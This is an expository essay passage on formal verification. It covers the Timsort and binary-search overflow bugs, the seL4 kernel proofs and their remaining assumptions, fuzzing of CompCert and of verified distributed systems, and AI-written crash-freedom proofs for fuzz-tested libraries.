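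KeY offers three models of Java's integers. In the first, integers are unlimited, as in the proof of binary search. De Gouw and colleagues call that model incorrect for Java and fit only for teaching and academic purposes. In the second, a proof normally succeeds only if no overflow can happen. The third reproduces Java's wrapping exactly. The team used the second and third, with the third for the binary search that helps Timsort extend short runs.

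The completed proof shows that Timsort finishes without an error, but not that it sorts. De Gouw and colleagues had planned to prove that too, but gave up on it after they found the bug. The condition they proved about the result is "true", the always-true statement that Ladkin used against Fetzer. The specification isn't vacuous, because it also requires the program to finish without an error, and proving that took about three months of work and more than 500 lines of specifications. But a program that returned at once and left the list unsorted would also satisfy the specification.

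Their second suggestion was to leave the program alone and reserve more places, based on a worst case worked out by hand. They advised against it because nobody could then state an invariant explaining why the program worked. Java's developers chose it anyway and raised the maximum number of places to 49.

The number 49 depended on a lemma that de Gouw and colleagues had proved by hand, which said that two neighbouring lengths can never both break the rule. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, showed that they can. Give Java's merging rule runs of 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27:

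| Event | Lengths in the table |
| --- | --- |
| Timsort adds the run of 26 | 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26 |
| It merges 8 and 7 | 109, 83, 25, 16, 15, 26 |
| It merges 16 and 15 | 109, 83, 25, 31, 26 |
| It merges 25 and 31, then stops | 109, 83, 56, 26 |
| It adds runs of 2 and 27 | 109, 83, 56, 26, 2, 27 |
| It merges 26 and 2, then stops | 109, 83, 56, 28, 27 |

At the end, 109 is less than 83 + 56, and 83 is less than 56 + 28. The hand proof relied on the assumption that when two runs merge in this situation, the earlier one is longer, but in the fourth row the earlier run has length 25 and the later one has length 31.

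Auger and colleagues then constructed an array that needs 50 places, and Java crashed again. They considered such a crash very unlikely to happen by accident. They also proved that 86 places are always enough and that the true requirement is not much lower. Java's developers had rejected 85 as "too expensive" in a comment in the program. Auger and colleagues recommended the first repair, which had a machine-checked proof.

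### Proved but not tried

Donald Knuth warned readers about bugs in some code because "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". John D. Cook, who quotes this, argues that people tend to make different mistakes in proofs than in programs. A program that has a proof and has passed its tests is therefore more likely to be right than one with only a proof or only tests. If a proof and a set of tests each independently missed one error in ten, only one error in a hundred would escape both.

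Bentley's program had been proved and tested, and both methods missed the same error because both relied on the assumption that arrays would be far smaller than a billion items. Nobody in the 1980s could have tested an array that large, but a tester who suspected the arithmetic could have simulated a machine with 8-bit integers, which have a maximum of 127. On such a machine, an array of 100 items is enough to trigger the error, because when low is 50 and high is 99, their sum wraps around to −107.

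Ordinary tests would rarely have exposed Timsort's fault. Long runs are rare in random data, and Timsort extends short ones to a minimum length, so most runs are about the same length. The crash requires millions of items in a contrived order, and constructing that order requires knowing how the invariant fails. Researchers learned this by attempting a proof, then confirmed the crash by running the program.

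Dan Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, thinks testing should rank above informal reasoning, contrary to what some people have concluded from Dijkstra's remark that testing never shows the absence of bugs. Luu agrees that tests cannot rule out every bug in a system too complex to verify formally, but a modern processor also has far too many interacting parts for anyone to reason about informally. People are also sure of things that are false. According to Luu, one famous Intel bug allegedly came from leaving out a test of something the designers "knew" was correct.

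Luu also disputes the claim that a test of one state reveals nothing about any other. When a random program generator finds a compiler bug, shrinking the failing program often reveals several more. Luu recalls customers finding only two bugs in seven and a half years at a chip company that relied mainly on testing, and one of those was a manufacturing fault. That is a better record than Dijkstra's argument would suggest, though it is one person's memory of one company and leaves out any bugs that customers never noticed.

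The enlarged table in Java is good evidence for Luu's ranking. The lemma behind it was more careful than most informal reasoning, since specialists in verification had written it out and published it. It was still wrong, and a single run of the program on the right array was enough to show that 49 places were too few. But Auger and colleagues noticed the error while writing a hand proof about Timsort's running time, not by testing.

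## The seL4 operating-system kernel

In July 2009, a group in Sydney finished a machine-checked proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. This was the strongest early evidence that proof could work on a whole system, and not only on small components such as Timsort and binary search.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It divides memory among programs, decides which of them runs next and passes messages between them. Nothing protects the machine from the kernel, so one fault in it can corrupt any program's data or give an attacker control of everything. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. seL4 is small enough to prove correct because it is a microkernel, which leaves file systems, networking and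 device drivers to ordinary programs and keeps those programs apart.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification states what each operation does but not how. The executable design, which they translated automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, fixes the algorithms and data structures. The C code is the version that people compile and run. One level refines the level above if it can do only what the level above allows. If the C code refines the design and the design refines the abstract specification, the C code also refines the abstract specification.

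One of seL4's six system calls, the requests a program can make to the kernel, is yield, with which a program gives up its turn. Suppose a drone runs four programs. Motor control has priority 9 but is waiting for a message. The radio and the camera have priority 5, the log has priority 2, and all three are ready to run. The camera program calls yield, and the kernel has to choose what runs next:

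| Level | Rule for choosing | Possible choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract specification | Any program that is ready, or the idle program, which does nothing | Radio, camera, log, idle |
| Executable design | Search the queues from the highest priority down and take the first program that is ready | Radio |
| C code | The same search, through linked lists in memory | Radio |

The design chooses the radio because the camera has moved to the back of their shared queue. The abstract specification allows that choice, so the design refines the specification in this case. The C code makes the same choice by following memory addresses from one list entry to the next, so its proof must also show that the addresses are valid and the lists are intact.

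To prove refinement for every possible run, the team defined what it means for a state of the C program to match a state of the design. They then showed that if the two match before a kernel operation, the design permits a step after which they match again. The match is therefore an invariant that holds after any number of operations. The proof places no restriction on what user programs do with their own memory, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It also implies that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

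The abstract specification places few constraints on scheduling. A kernel that always chose the idle program, and never ran anything useful, would satisfy the rule in the first row. The executable design rules out such a kernel, but no one could conclude from the abstract specification alone that every program gets a turn.

### What the proof found

The attempt to prove the kernel correct exposed errors at both stages:

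| How the errors came to light | Approximate number | Typical errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving that the design refines the abstract specification | 250 | Missing checks on input, side effects that broke an invariant |
| Student projects and work on a version for another processor | 16 in the C code | Not described |
| Proving that the C code refines the design | 144 in the C code | Typing mistakes, misreadings of the design |

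In one case, a hardware component returned 255 to indicate that no interrupt (a signal from a device that needs attention) was waiting, but one line of C compared the result with 0. Many of the mistakes were equally simple, yet could crash the kernel or open a security hole. Comparing 16 with 144 is not a fair way to judge testing against proof, because student projects are not a systematic set of tests. But simple typing mistakes were also common in the Haskell design, which the team had tested relatively well.

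The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80 per cent of the effort in the first stage. One is that if a program has permission to reply to another program, the other must be waiting for a reply. Every operation in the kernel has to preserve each invariant, including operations that seem unrelated to it.

The full proof had about 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that it would fill 3,500 pages. It covered 7,500 lines of C, with about 27 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with about 67 in the example De Millo and colleagues gave. Isabelle, the proof tool, could check the proof, though De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would want to read one that long.

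### What it cost

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give these figures for the original work and for later proofs:

| Work | Person-years |
| --- | --- |
| Designing, writing and testing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools and libraries for the proof | 9 |
| Proving the design against the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proving the C code against the design | 3 |
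| Proving integrity | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Proving the compiled code | 2 |

The 2014 paper puts the cost of the original kernel and its proof at $362 per line of code, and estimates that a team with the same tools and methods could do the same for a similar kernel at $127 per line. It cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. That level does not require a proof about the code. The 2009 paper had given the figure as $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4, which the 2014 paper corrected as "an embarrassing typo". Proof is still cheaper at the corrected figure, although this compares one project's estimated costs with a rule of thumb.

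The result does not extend easily to larger systems. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. A conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as seL4, so if its specification were a thousand times as long, the 11 person-years of work specific to seL4 would become 11 million person-years. Dividing a system into independent modules reduces the effort. AI is also reducing it, as *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports for the messaging software Signal.

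De Millo and colleagues had also argued that constant change would make proofs of real programs useless. seL4's developers have repaired the proof after each change, but the effort required has varied widely. A small optimisation that took one day to write took two or three to prove. A new kind of reply permission, which affected less than 5 per cent of the code, broke so many invariants that the repair took a person-year. The effort depends more on how many invariants a change affects than on how many lines it adds.

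### From the C code to security

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. A later proof removed that assumption by comparing, mostly automatically, the meaning of each compiled function with that of its C source. The comparison found no compiler errors that affected the kernel. The method checks only the compiled seL4 code, so the compiler could still mistranslate other programs.

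A kernel could meet its specification and still let one program interfere with another, if the specification allowed it. The team therefore proved that, under the abstract specification, a program cannot change anything without permission (integrity) or learn anything without permission (confidentiality). The C code can do only what the abstract specification allows, so the integrity proof carried over to it directly, which is why that proof took only 7.4 person-months.

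Confidentiality was harder, because refinement does not always preserve secrecy. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to set a public variable to either 0 or 1. A kernel that sets it to 0 when a secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise, satisfies the specification but reveals the secret. Klein and colleagues had to write a version of the specification that removed any kernel choices whose results a user program could see, then repair the earlier proofs to match. They also changed the scheduler so that separated groups of programs ran in fixed turns, since the old scheduler's choices could reveal what another group was doing.

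The confidentiality proof compares two runs that look the same to one group of programs but may differ elsewhere, and shows that they still look the same to that group after each step. This holds only if the system switches off all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention.

### What the proofs still assume

At the 2009 conference where they presented the work, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4 Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, opened with a slide announcing "0 bugs" and a footnote, "conditions apply". Most of those conditions remain, according to seL4's list of assumptions and seL4's *Verified Configurations*:

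| Assumption | What has happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| The compiler and linker are correct | Replaced by the proof about compiled code, on supported processors with the right settings |
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | Still assumed, after manual review |
| The start-up code is correct | Still assumed; the team proved the design of an earlier version |
| The kernel manages its caches and address tables correctly | Still assumed; a formal model of the address hardware exists for one older Arm design |
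| Devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory | Still assumed; the proofs do not cover the hardware that can restrict devices |
| The processor works as its makers specify | Can fail, for example under Rowhammer attacks |
| The model includes every way to pass information | Known to be false, because it leaves out timing |

Rowhammer attacks read the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. This happens even when the C code is correct, so no proof about the code can prevent it.

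The developers proved a list of conditions that should keep the kernel's own memory consistent when the kernel accesses it. They drew up the list by hand, and they acknowledge on their page that "you have to trust us" that it is complete. Isabelle checked every condition on the list but could not check whether any were missing.

Isabelle is also part of the trusted base. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle. Such a bug would undermine the seL4 proof only if the proof depended on it.

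### Secrets in the time a program takes

Two isolated programs can communicate without changing anything that the seL4 model describes. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Suppose the two programs take turns on the same processor. To send a 1, the first fills the cache with its own data, and to send a 0 it does nothing. The second then measures how long it takes to read some of its own data. A slow read means 1, because the first program's data has pushed the second's out of the cache.

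This leak is a timing channel. The confidentiality theorem remains true despite it because the theorem's model has neither a clock nor a cache. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that recover secrets from traces left in the cache by instructions that the processor had started and then abandoned. Klein and colleagues had stated in 2014 that the proof established very little about timing channels, and Heiser says the same in 2026, though work to address them is under way. Part of the difficulty is that official processor descriptions deliberately omit timing, so there is no precise account of it on which to base a proof.

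Timing was also a problem when no attacker was involved. The developers calculated that seL4 could take around one second to respond to an interrupt in the worst case, far too slow for a medical implant or an aircraft. The kernel still met its specification, which did not cover timing. Changes to the code reduced the calculated worst case to 481 microseconds, although not all of those changes had been verified by 2014.

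The team also found faults in parts the first proof did not cover. When they tried to verify a fast route for messages, which the 2009 proof had left out, they found several defects that occurred in rare cases. When they tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, the verified kernel crashed because their instructions for linking the compiled parts had relied on how the old compiler behaved.

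In 2009, Klein and colleagues wrote that verified code no longer needs "implementation bug fixes", a common kind of change. They repeated this in 2014, after nearly five more years of work on the kernel. This is the developers' own account, but they had kept detailed records and also reported the crash and the one-second delay.

### Attacks on a helicopter and a drone

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded trials in which attackers tried to take over aircraft that used seL4. One of these aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2015, professional hackers were given six weeks and access to one of its less critical computer systems, but they could not break out of that system and disrupt the helicopter's operation. During a flight in 2017, attackers used malicious camera software and an infected USB stick against the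 helicopter's mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

In 2021, DARPA invited visitors at the hacker conference DEF CON to steal a drone. Heiser reports that nobody managed to compromise the system built on seL4.

These trials tested whole systems, including how the software was divided into isolated parts and what permissions each part had. They were a useful complement to the proof because they could have exposed a badly configured system or a false assumption about the hardware. But as tests, they showed only that particular attackers failed in the time they had. An intruder kept away from the flight controls might still have been able to learn secrets through timing.

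### The proofs in 2026

The proofs are now more than a million lines long. Proofcraft (2026), a company whose chief scientist is Klein, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August, after the integrity proof in 2025. In June it finished the first correctness proof of a version that lets safety-critical and less critical programs share a processor safely, though so far only for RISC-V processors. It also verified a scheduler that can load new timetables while the system runs. Previously, the confidentiality proof required a single timetable fixed in advance.

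All these proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core, while most modern processors have several. Proofcraft is extending them to systems in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. The carmaker NIO has sold cars that use seL4 since 2024, but including the kernel in a product is not enough to make the proofs apply to it. Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that some configurations have no proof, and that even a verified kernel cannot isolate programs if the system's designer gives them the wrong permissions.

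### Hand in hand

Dijkstra advised programmers in 1972 to let "correctness proof and program grow hand in hand". seL4's developers did this to a considerable extent. They designed the kernel to check for interrupts only at a few points, so that less could happen between one step and the next. The kernel handles most requests in two phases. It first makes all the necessary checks without changing anything, then carries out the request in a phase that cannot fail. The team found that simplifying the design for the proof often improved it in other ways too.

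Klein sounds like Dijkstra when he explains in *Correct OS kernel?* that the idea behind verification is that programs are "just mathematics in the end". But Dijkstra wanted programmers to derive each part of a program from what it had to achieve, which should leave few errors for a later proof to find. The seL4 team instead wrote the C code by hand from the design and then found 144 errors in it. They also ran the Haskell prototype on simulated hardware from an early stage, while Dijkstra wanted his students to have no machine that could run their programs.

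The seL4 team was still revising its specification while it worked on the proof, although Dijkstra's firewall separates deciding what a program should do from proving that it does it. Proving the design led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the design, and about half of these concerned errors.

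## Bug hunts in a verified compiler and verified distributed systems

Most of what is known about seL4's faults comes from the team that built it, but outsiders have hunted for errors in other verified software. A hunt published in 2011 covered the compiler CompCert, and one published in 2017 covered three distributed systems, which store copies of data on several computers and have to keep them consistent.

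### What CompCert's theorem covers

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into processor instructions, and usually rewrites it to run faster. A mistake in the compiler can make a correct program fail, and reading the program will not show why. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof in Rocq. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives its size as 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages it translates between, and 32,000 are the proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts the work at about three person-years.

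Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, state the theorem with two conditions. If CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, then the assembly code (a readable form of the processor's instructions) has the same observable behaviour as the source. Where C allows several behaviours, the compiled code must follow one of them.

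CompCert's correctness theorem covers only programs that the compiler accepts and whose behavior C defines. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only using CompCert can show that it accepts the programs people write. C leaves signed integer overflow undefined, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a binary search in C once the signed sum low + high overflows.

### Testing compilers with random programs

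Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Nobody knows what a random program should print, so they compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from its variables. If two compiled versions print 1207 and a third prints 88, the third compiler is probably wrong. This method would fail if most of the compilers made the same mistake, but they never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer.

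The comparison works only if each program has exactly one correct result. The C standard that Csmith targets has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of situation where a compiler may choose what to do. Csmith therefore builds a program piece by piece and throws away any piece that would make the result ambiguous. For example, it drops the call to f from p + f() if f might change p, because C lets the compiler evaluate either one first. It also adds checks around arithmetic that could overflow. Donaldson, who moved from formal verification to fuzzing, sees this need for exact reasoning about what programs mean as a link between the two fields.

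All 11 compilers crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two open-source compilers where they spent most of their effort. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority.

One version of LLVM simplified the test "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3". This kind of simplification is sound when the first number is less than the second, since "x = 2 or x < 5" means the same as "x < 5". But 0 is not less than −3, so the rule does not apply here. LLVM compared the two numbers as if neither could be negative, so it read the 32 bits of −3 as 4,294,967,293. The compiled program therefore gave the wrong answer when x was 0. An incorrect check on when to apply an optimisation was the most common cause of the bugs the researchers found. Anyone trying to prove this optimisation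 correct would have had to show that the first number was less than the second, and would have failed.

### Where CompCert went wrong

Yang and colleagues also found faults in CompCert, but in different places:

| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM | CompCert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front end, which reads the C program | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Middle end, which optimises it | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end, which produces assembly code | 17 | 74 | 2 |
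| Not classified | 13 | 43 | A handful of crashes |

The six front-end bugs were in code that the proof did not cover. In one, a C program tested whether −1 is at most "1 and x". In C, "1 and x" is either 0 or 1, so the test is always true, but it came out false in the code CompCert generated for PowerPC processors. The two back-end bugs came from a gap in the model of the PowerPC. One instruction can hold a number from −32,768 to 32,767, and CompCert put −44,432 there. The model left out this limit, so the proof did not rule out numbers beyond it. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the result, so nobody could run it.

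CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end, including C's automatic conversions between number types. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent testing the development version with Csmith had revealed no cases where it generated wrong code.

This result is impressive, but CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC and LLVM, so it has fewer places for bugs to occur. Csmith's programs also contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so they did not test how CompCert handles these features.

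Unverified compilers still have many bugs. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 from a 72-hour campaign, 60 in GCC and 62 in LLVM. Only 48 came from programs that compile, so the total is not comparable with Csmith's.

Linux lets people load small programs, called BPF programs, into the running kernel, and a checker can require a certificate proving that such a program is safe. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker and compares it with an unverified one, called BCF, on about 64 million altered certificates. The verified checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Fuzzing exposed five numbered bugs in BCF, two of which had not been found any other way. Keel's developers ran the comparison themselves, but they gave both checkers the same inputs, which was not true of the comparison between CompCert and GCC. They describe fuzzing as a test of "what the proof trusts", such as the compiler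 and the assumed meaning of the C code.

### After the proof ends

CompCert's proof ends with a data structure that describes assembly instructions. Unverified code then prints the instructions as text and expands a few compound operations into several instructions each. Monniaux and Boulmé found that most of CompCert's later bugs were in these last steps. For one rare instruction, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, CompCert printed the operands in the wrong order. Randomly generated programs exposed another bug in a version of CompCert for Kalray processors, which printed "nand" as "and". For 6 and 3, that gives 2 instead of −3. On four kinds of processor, CompCert could also produce wrong code for copying a block of memory, because it incorrectly checked whether two registers (storage locations inside the processor) were the same.

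CompCert's specification lists the registers that each compound operation overwrites, and several lists were incomplete. These mistakes apparently never led to wrong code, because no part of CompCert happened to keep lasting data in the missing registers. But if a programmer had added an optimisation that kept data there and proved it correct, the compiler would have produced wrong code even though the proof was valid.

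CompCert's model also assumes that a program's request for memory always succeeds. In theory, an optimisation proved correct under this assumption could remove a program's own check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no problems in the verified parts of CompCert. Researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, the proof assistant that checks CompCert's proofs, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that anyone would hit such a bug by accident, prove something false about a compiler and notice nothing. They complain that specialists devote much attention to logical axioms and to the tool that turns Rocq code into a runnable program, although they found no bugs in either that affected CompCert's output. They would rather see systematic tests of the code that prints assembly and a comparison of the assembly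 model with real processors. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (2023) describes how developers of CompCert extensions combine tests with proofs.

Another remedy is to prove more of the compiler. Framatome uses CompCert to compile safety software for nuclear reactors, and that software copies a lot of memory. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, Berard and Kreckel (2026) describe a modified CompCert that brings most of the expansion of memory copies into the proof. Proved code now decides how to split a copy, for instance nine bytes into two four-byte pieces and a single byte. The remaining unproved step only translates each piece. The change also made the copying routines they measured 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet put the modified compiler into its product and expects to keep testing its systems as a whole.

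Extending a proof in this way used to take a specialist months. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof for one stage of another verified compiler in about four days. Writing a comparable proof by hand had taken its author several months.

### Three systems that keep copies of data

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps the same data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi are meant to behave like a single computer even when some servers fail. Chapar offers a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, under which anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

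The proofs cover the protocol, the rules the servers follow to stay in agreement. Unverified code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The researchers read the code and documentation, listed each system's assumptions, and wrote tests for them. They also built a fuzzer that duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes, and returns false errors from the operating system.

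Whenever the researchers found a bug in one of the three verified distributed systems, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They used analogy only to decide where to look.

They found 16 bugs:

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |

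IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three, which may explain why its shim layer had no bugs. Of the 11 shim-layer bugs in Verdi and Chapar, 9 could make servers crash or hang.

### An update that arrives twice

One of Chapar's bugs shows how a false assumption about the network can defeat a valid proof. Suppose Ann sets a shared item called "question" to "draft" and then changes it to "Lunch?". Bob reads "Lunch?" and sets "answer" to "Yes". Carol uses a third server, which receives everyone's updates over the network:

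| Update reaching Carol's server | question | answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's first update | draft | (empty) |
| Ann's second update | Lunch? | (empty) |
| Bob's update | Lunch? | Yes |
| A second copy of Ann's first update | draft | Yes |

Before applying an update, the server checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. Ann's old update passes this check because everything it depends on arrived long ago, so it overwrites the newer one. Carol then sees Bob's answer but not the question that prompted it, which violates causal consistency.

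The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers communicated by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, repeat or reorder packets. If a packet was lost, the receiving server never got that update and could then hold back later updates that depended on it. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds as long as the network matches their model, and suggested replacing UDP or adding acknowledgements. Their defence of the theorem is correct, but the servers they had built used UDP, which does not meet the theorem's condition.

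Verdi relied on similar assumptions about the operating system. Its code handled each read as a complete client request, though the system may deliver a request in pieces, and a partial request crashed the server. It also deleted its old saved copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. If Verdi could not open the saved copy when it restarted, it proceeded as if none existed. A temporary error, such as too many open files, could therefore make it answer as if earlier operations had never happened.

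### Faults in specifications and tools

IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, by recognising repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. With the feature disabled, a repeated request to add one to a counter could add two. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not include this requirement in their definition of correct behaviour. Fonseca and colleagues counted the omission as a bug because applications generally rely on each request being carried out exactly once.

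Chapar's specification bug was in a test program for clients. The program was supposed to check that anyone who saw the message "Uploaded" could also see the new photo. Instead, after establishing that the message was "Uploaded", it checked that the message was not empty, so the check could never fail.

To find omissions like IronFleet's, the researchers wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a program and reports when the rest still passes verification. This resembles Gerhart and Yelowitz's advice to look for an absurd program that satisfies the specification. For three of IronFleet's functions, the tool took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to rediscover the omission.

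The verification tools had a more alarming fault. The IronFleet package included the wrong libraries for its automatic prover, so the prover crashed whenever it started. The tool that managed the prover read an error count of zero and stopped before the line that reported the crash. It then reported any program as verified, even one with a false assertion. The bug was in how the tool handled the prover's output, and the researchers found no critical bugs in the parts of the verifier that do the reasoning.

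Other researchers have used fuzzing to look for errors in verification tools. Testing with Csmith uncovered fifty bugs in Frama-C, which analyses C programs, and Frama-C also exposed bugs in Csmith. Boonriong, Zetzsche and Donaldson designed a way to run a short fuzzing campaign whenever somebody proposes a change to the compiler for Dafny, the language in which most of IronFleet is written. Yet Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in such tools are very dangerous in practice. Fonseca and colleagues give a reason for this doubt. A verified component can lack a property that its developers believe they have proved only if the program contains a mistake and a flaw in the specification or the tools hides that same mistake.

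### How far the counts can be trusted

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study, searched specifically for protocol bugs, and found none. They also read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users, and because reading bug reports differs from hunting for new bugs. Protocol bugs made up about 2 per cent of those reports, so a random sample of 16 would include no protocol bug about 70 per cent of the time. The long search is therefore better evidence for the proofs than the difference between 0 and 12 protocol bugs.

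The study does not establish a bug rate for verified software in general, because it covered only three research prototypes and nobody knows how many bugs the researchers missed. They also excluded faults in the operating system and hardware, so their results do not show that those layers are sound. Their conclusion that errors cluster where verified code meets unverified code is well supported for the code they examined.

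Similar results have come from quite different software. The tester of the compression program lean-zip compares it with CompCert in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes verified checkers built by AI agents, reports that independent reviewers found defects in specifications and trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed. It adds that a verified checker "that prints the wrong verdict is unverified", which applies equally to CompCert's printing code.

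If errors cluster at the boundary, testers can concentrate there. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test only the unproved parts, and these tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Supporters of proof can fairly claim that determined outsiders found no mistake in the logic of CompCert's optimisations or of the three protocols, though critics can fairly reply that users could still have got wrong answers, lost data or had a server crash. One Verdi crash supports both claims. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server used a function generated from verified code to list the requests that server had missed. The function called itself once for each entry and ran out of memory for tracking the calls. Its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would need. The lagging server could then crash each new leader in the same way until the whole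 system stopped.

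## AI-written proofs for 123 libraries and for Signal

Specialists spent years on the proofs of seL4 and CompCert, about 20 person-years for seL4 and its tools. In the autumn of 2026, AI models wrote far longer proofs in a few weeks. In October, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced proofs that test programs for 123 open-source libraries cannot crash under stated conditions. In November, Google DeepMind announced proofs about part of the messaging software Signal.

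### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A library is code that other programs use for a common job, such as reading an image or a compressed file. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on many inputs to look for one that causes a crash. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes each input to the library as a string of bytes.

Suppose a library reads files of seven-byte records, and the first four bytes of each file give the number of records, n. A test might exercise this code:

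```
if the file has fewer than 4 bytes: stop
n := the number in the first 4 bytes
reserve 7·n bytes of memory
for each complete record in the file, up to n of them:
    copy its 7 bytes into the reserved memory
```

If n is 3, the program reserves 21 bytes, which is enough. But on a machine that multiplies 32-bit numbers, a product above 4,294,967,295 wraps around, much as low + high did in binary search. If n is 613,566,757, the exact product is 4,294,967,299, but the machine computes 3. The program then reserves three bytes and copies seven, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. For a file with one record, only six of the 4.3 billion possible values of n cause this, so a fuzzer that picks values at random could run for a long time without finding one.

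Anthropic and Theorem kept the entry points of existing fuzz tests but covered all inputs up to a size limit instead of a sample. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem for each program is that it exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

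To prove this about the record reader, Claude would have to show that the reserved memory has room for every record the program copies. It doesn't always have room, so the proof would fail at that step. If the program first rejected any n above 613,566,756, the product could never wrap and the step would succeed.

The library developers had written these tests for another purpose, so nobody chose the specifications to suit the proofs. This partly answers the objection by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that in practice people adjust a specification to match the program. But the resulting specifications are weak. A library would never crash if it ignored its input and stopped at once, or if a careless repair made it reject every file.

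Claude also worked from a stronger specification where one existed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard.

### Why the proofs are about compiled code

The library proofs are about machine instructions for RISC-V, a freely published processor design, rather than the libraries' source code. A proof about C source needs a model of C, including everything that C leaves undefined, and anyone who relies on the proof must also trust the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that one model of the machine works for programs in every language, whereas proofs about source code need a separate model for each language.

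Each proof applies only to one compiled version. The model describes a single-threaded program in one file that contains all the code it needs, running on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a version of Linux that behaves as described. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them to glibc, the usual C library on Linux, when the program starts. The RISC-V proofs used musl, a simpler C library.

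A theorem about a program can be true on one machine and false on another. In the record reader, the product is 4,294,967,299, which does not wrap on a machine that multiplies 64-bit numbers. A valid proof for that machine would not cover the same source compiled for a 32-bit one.

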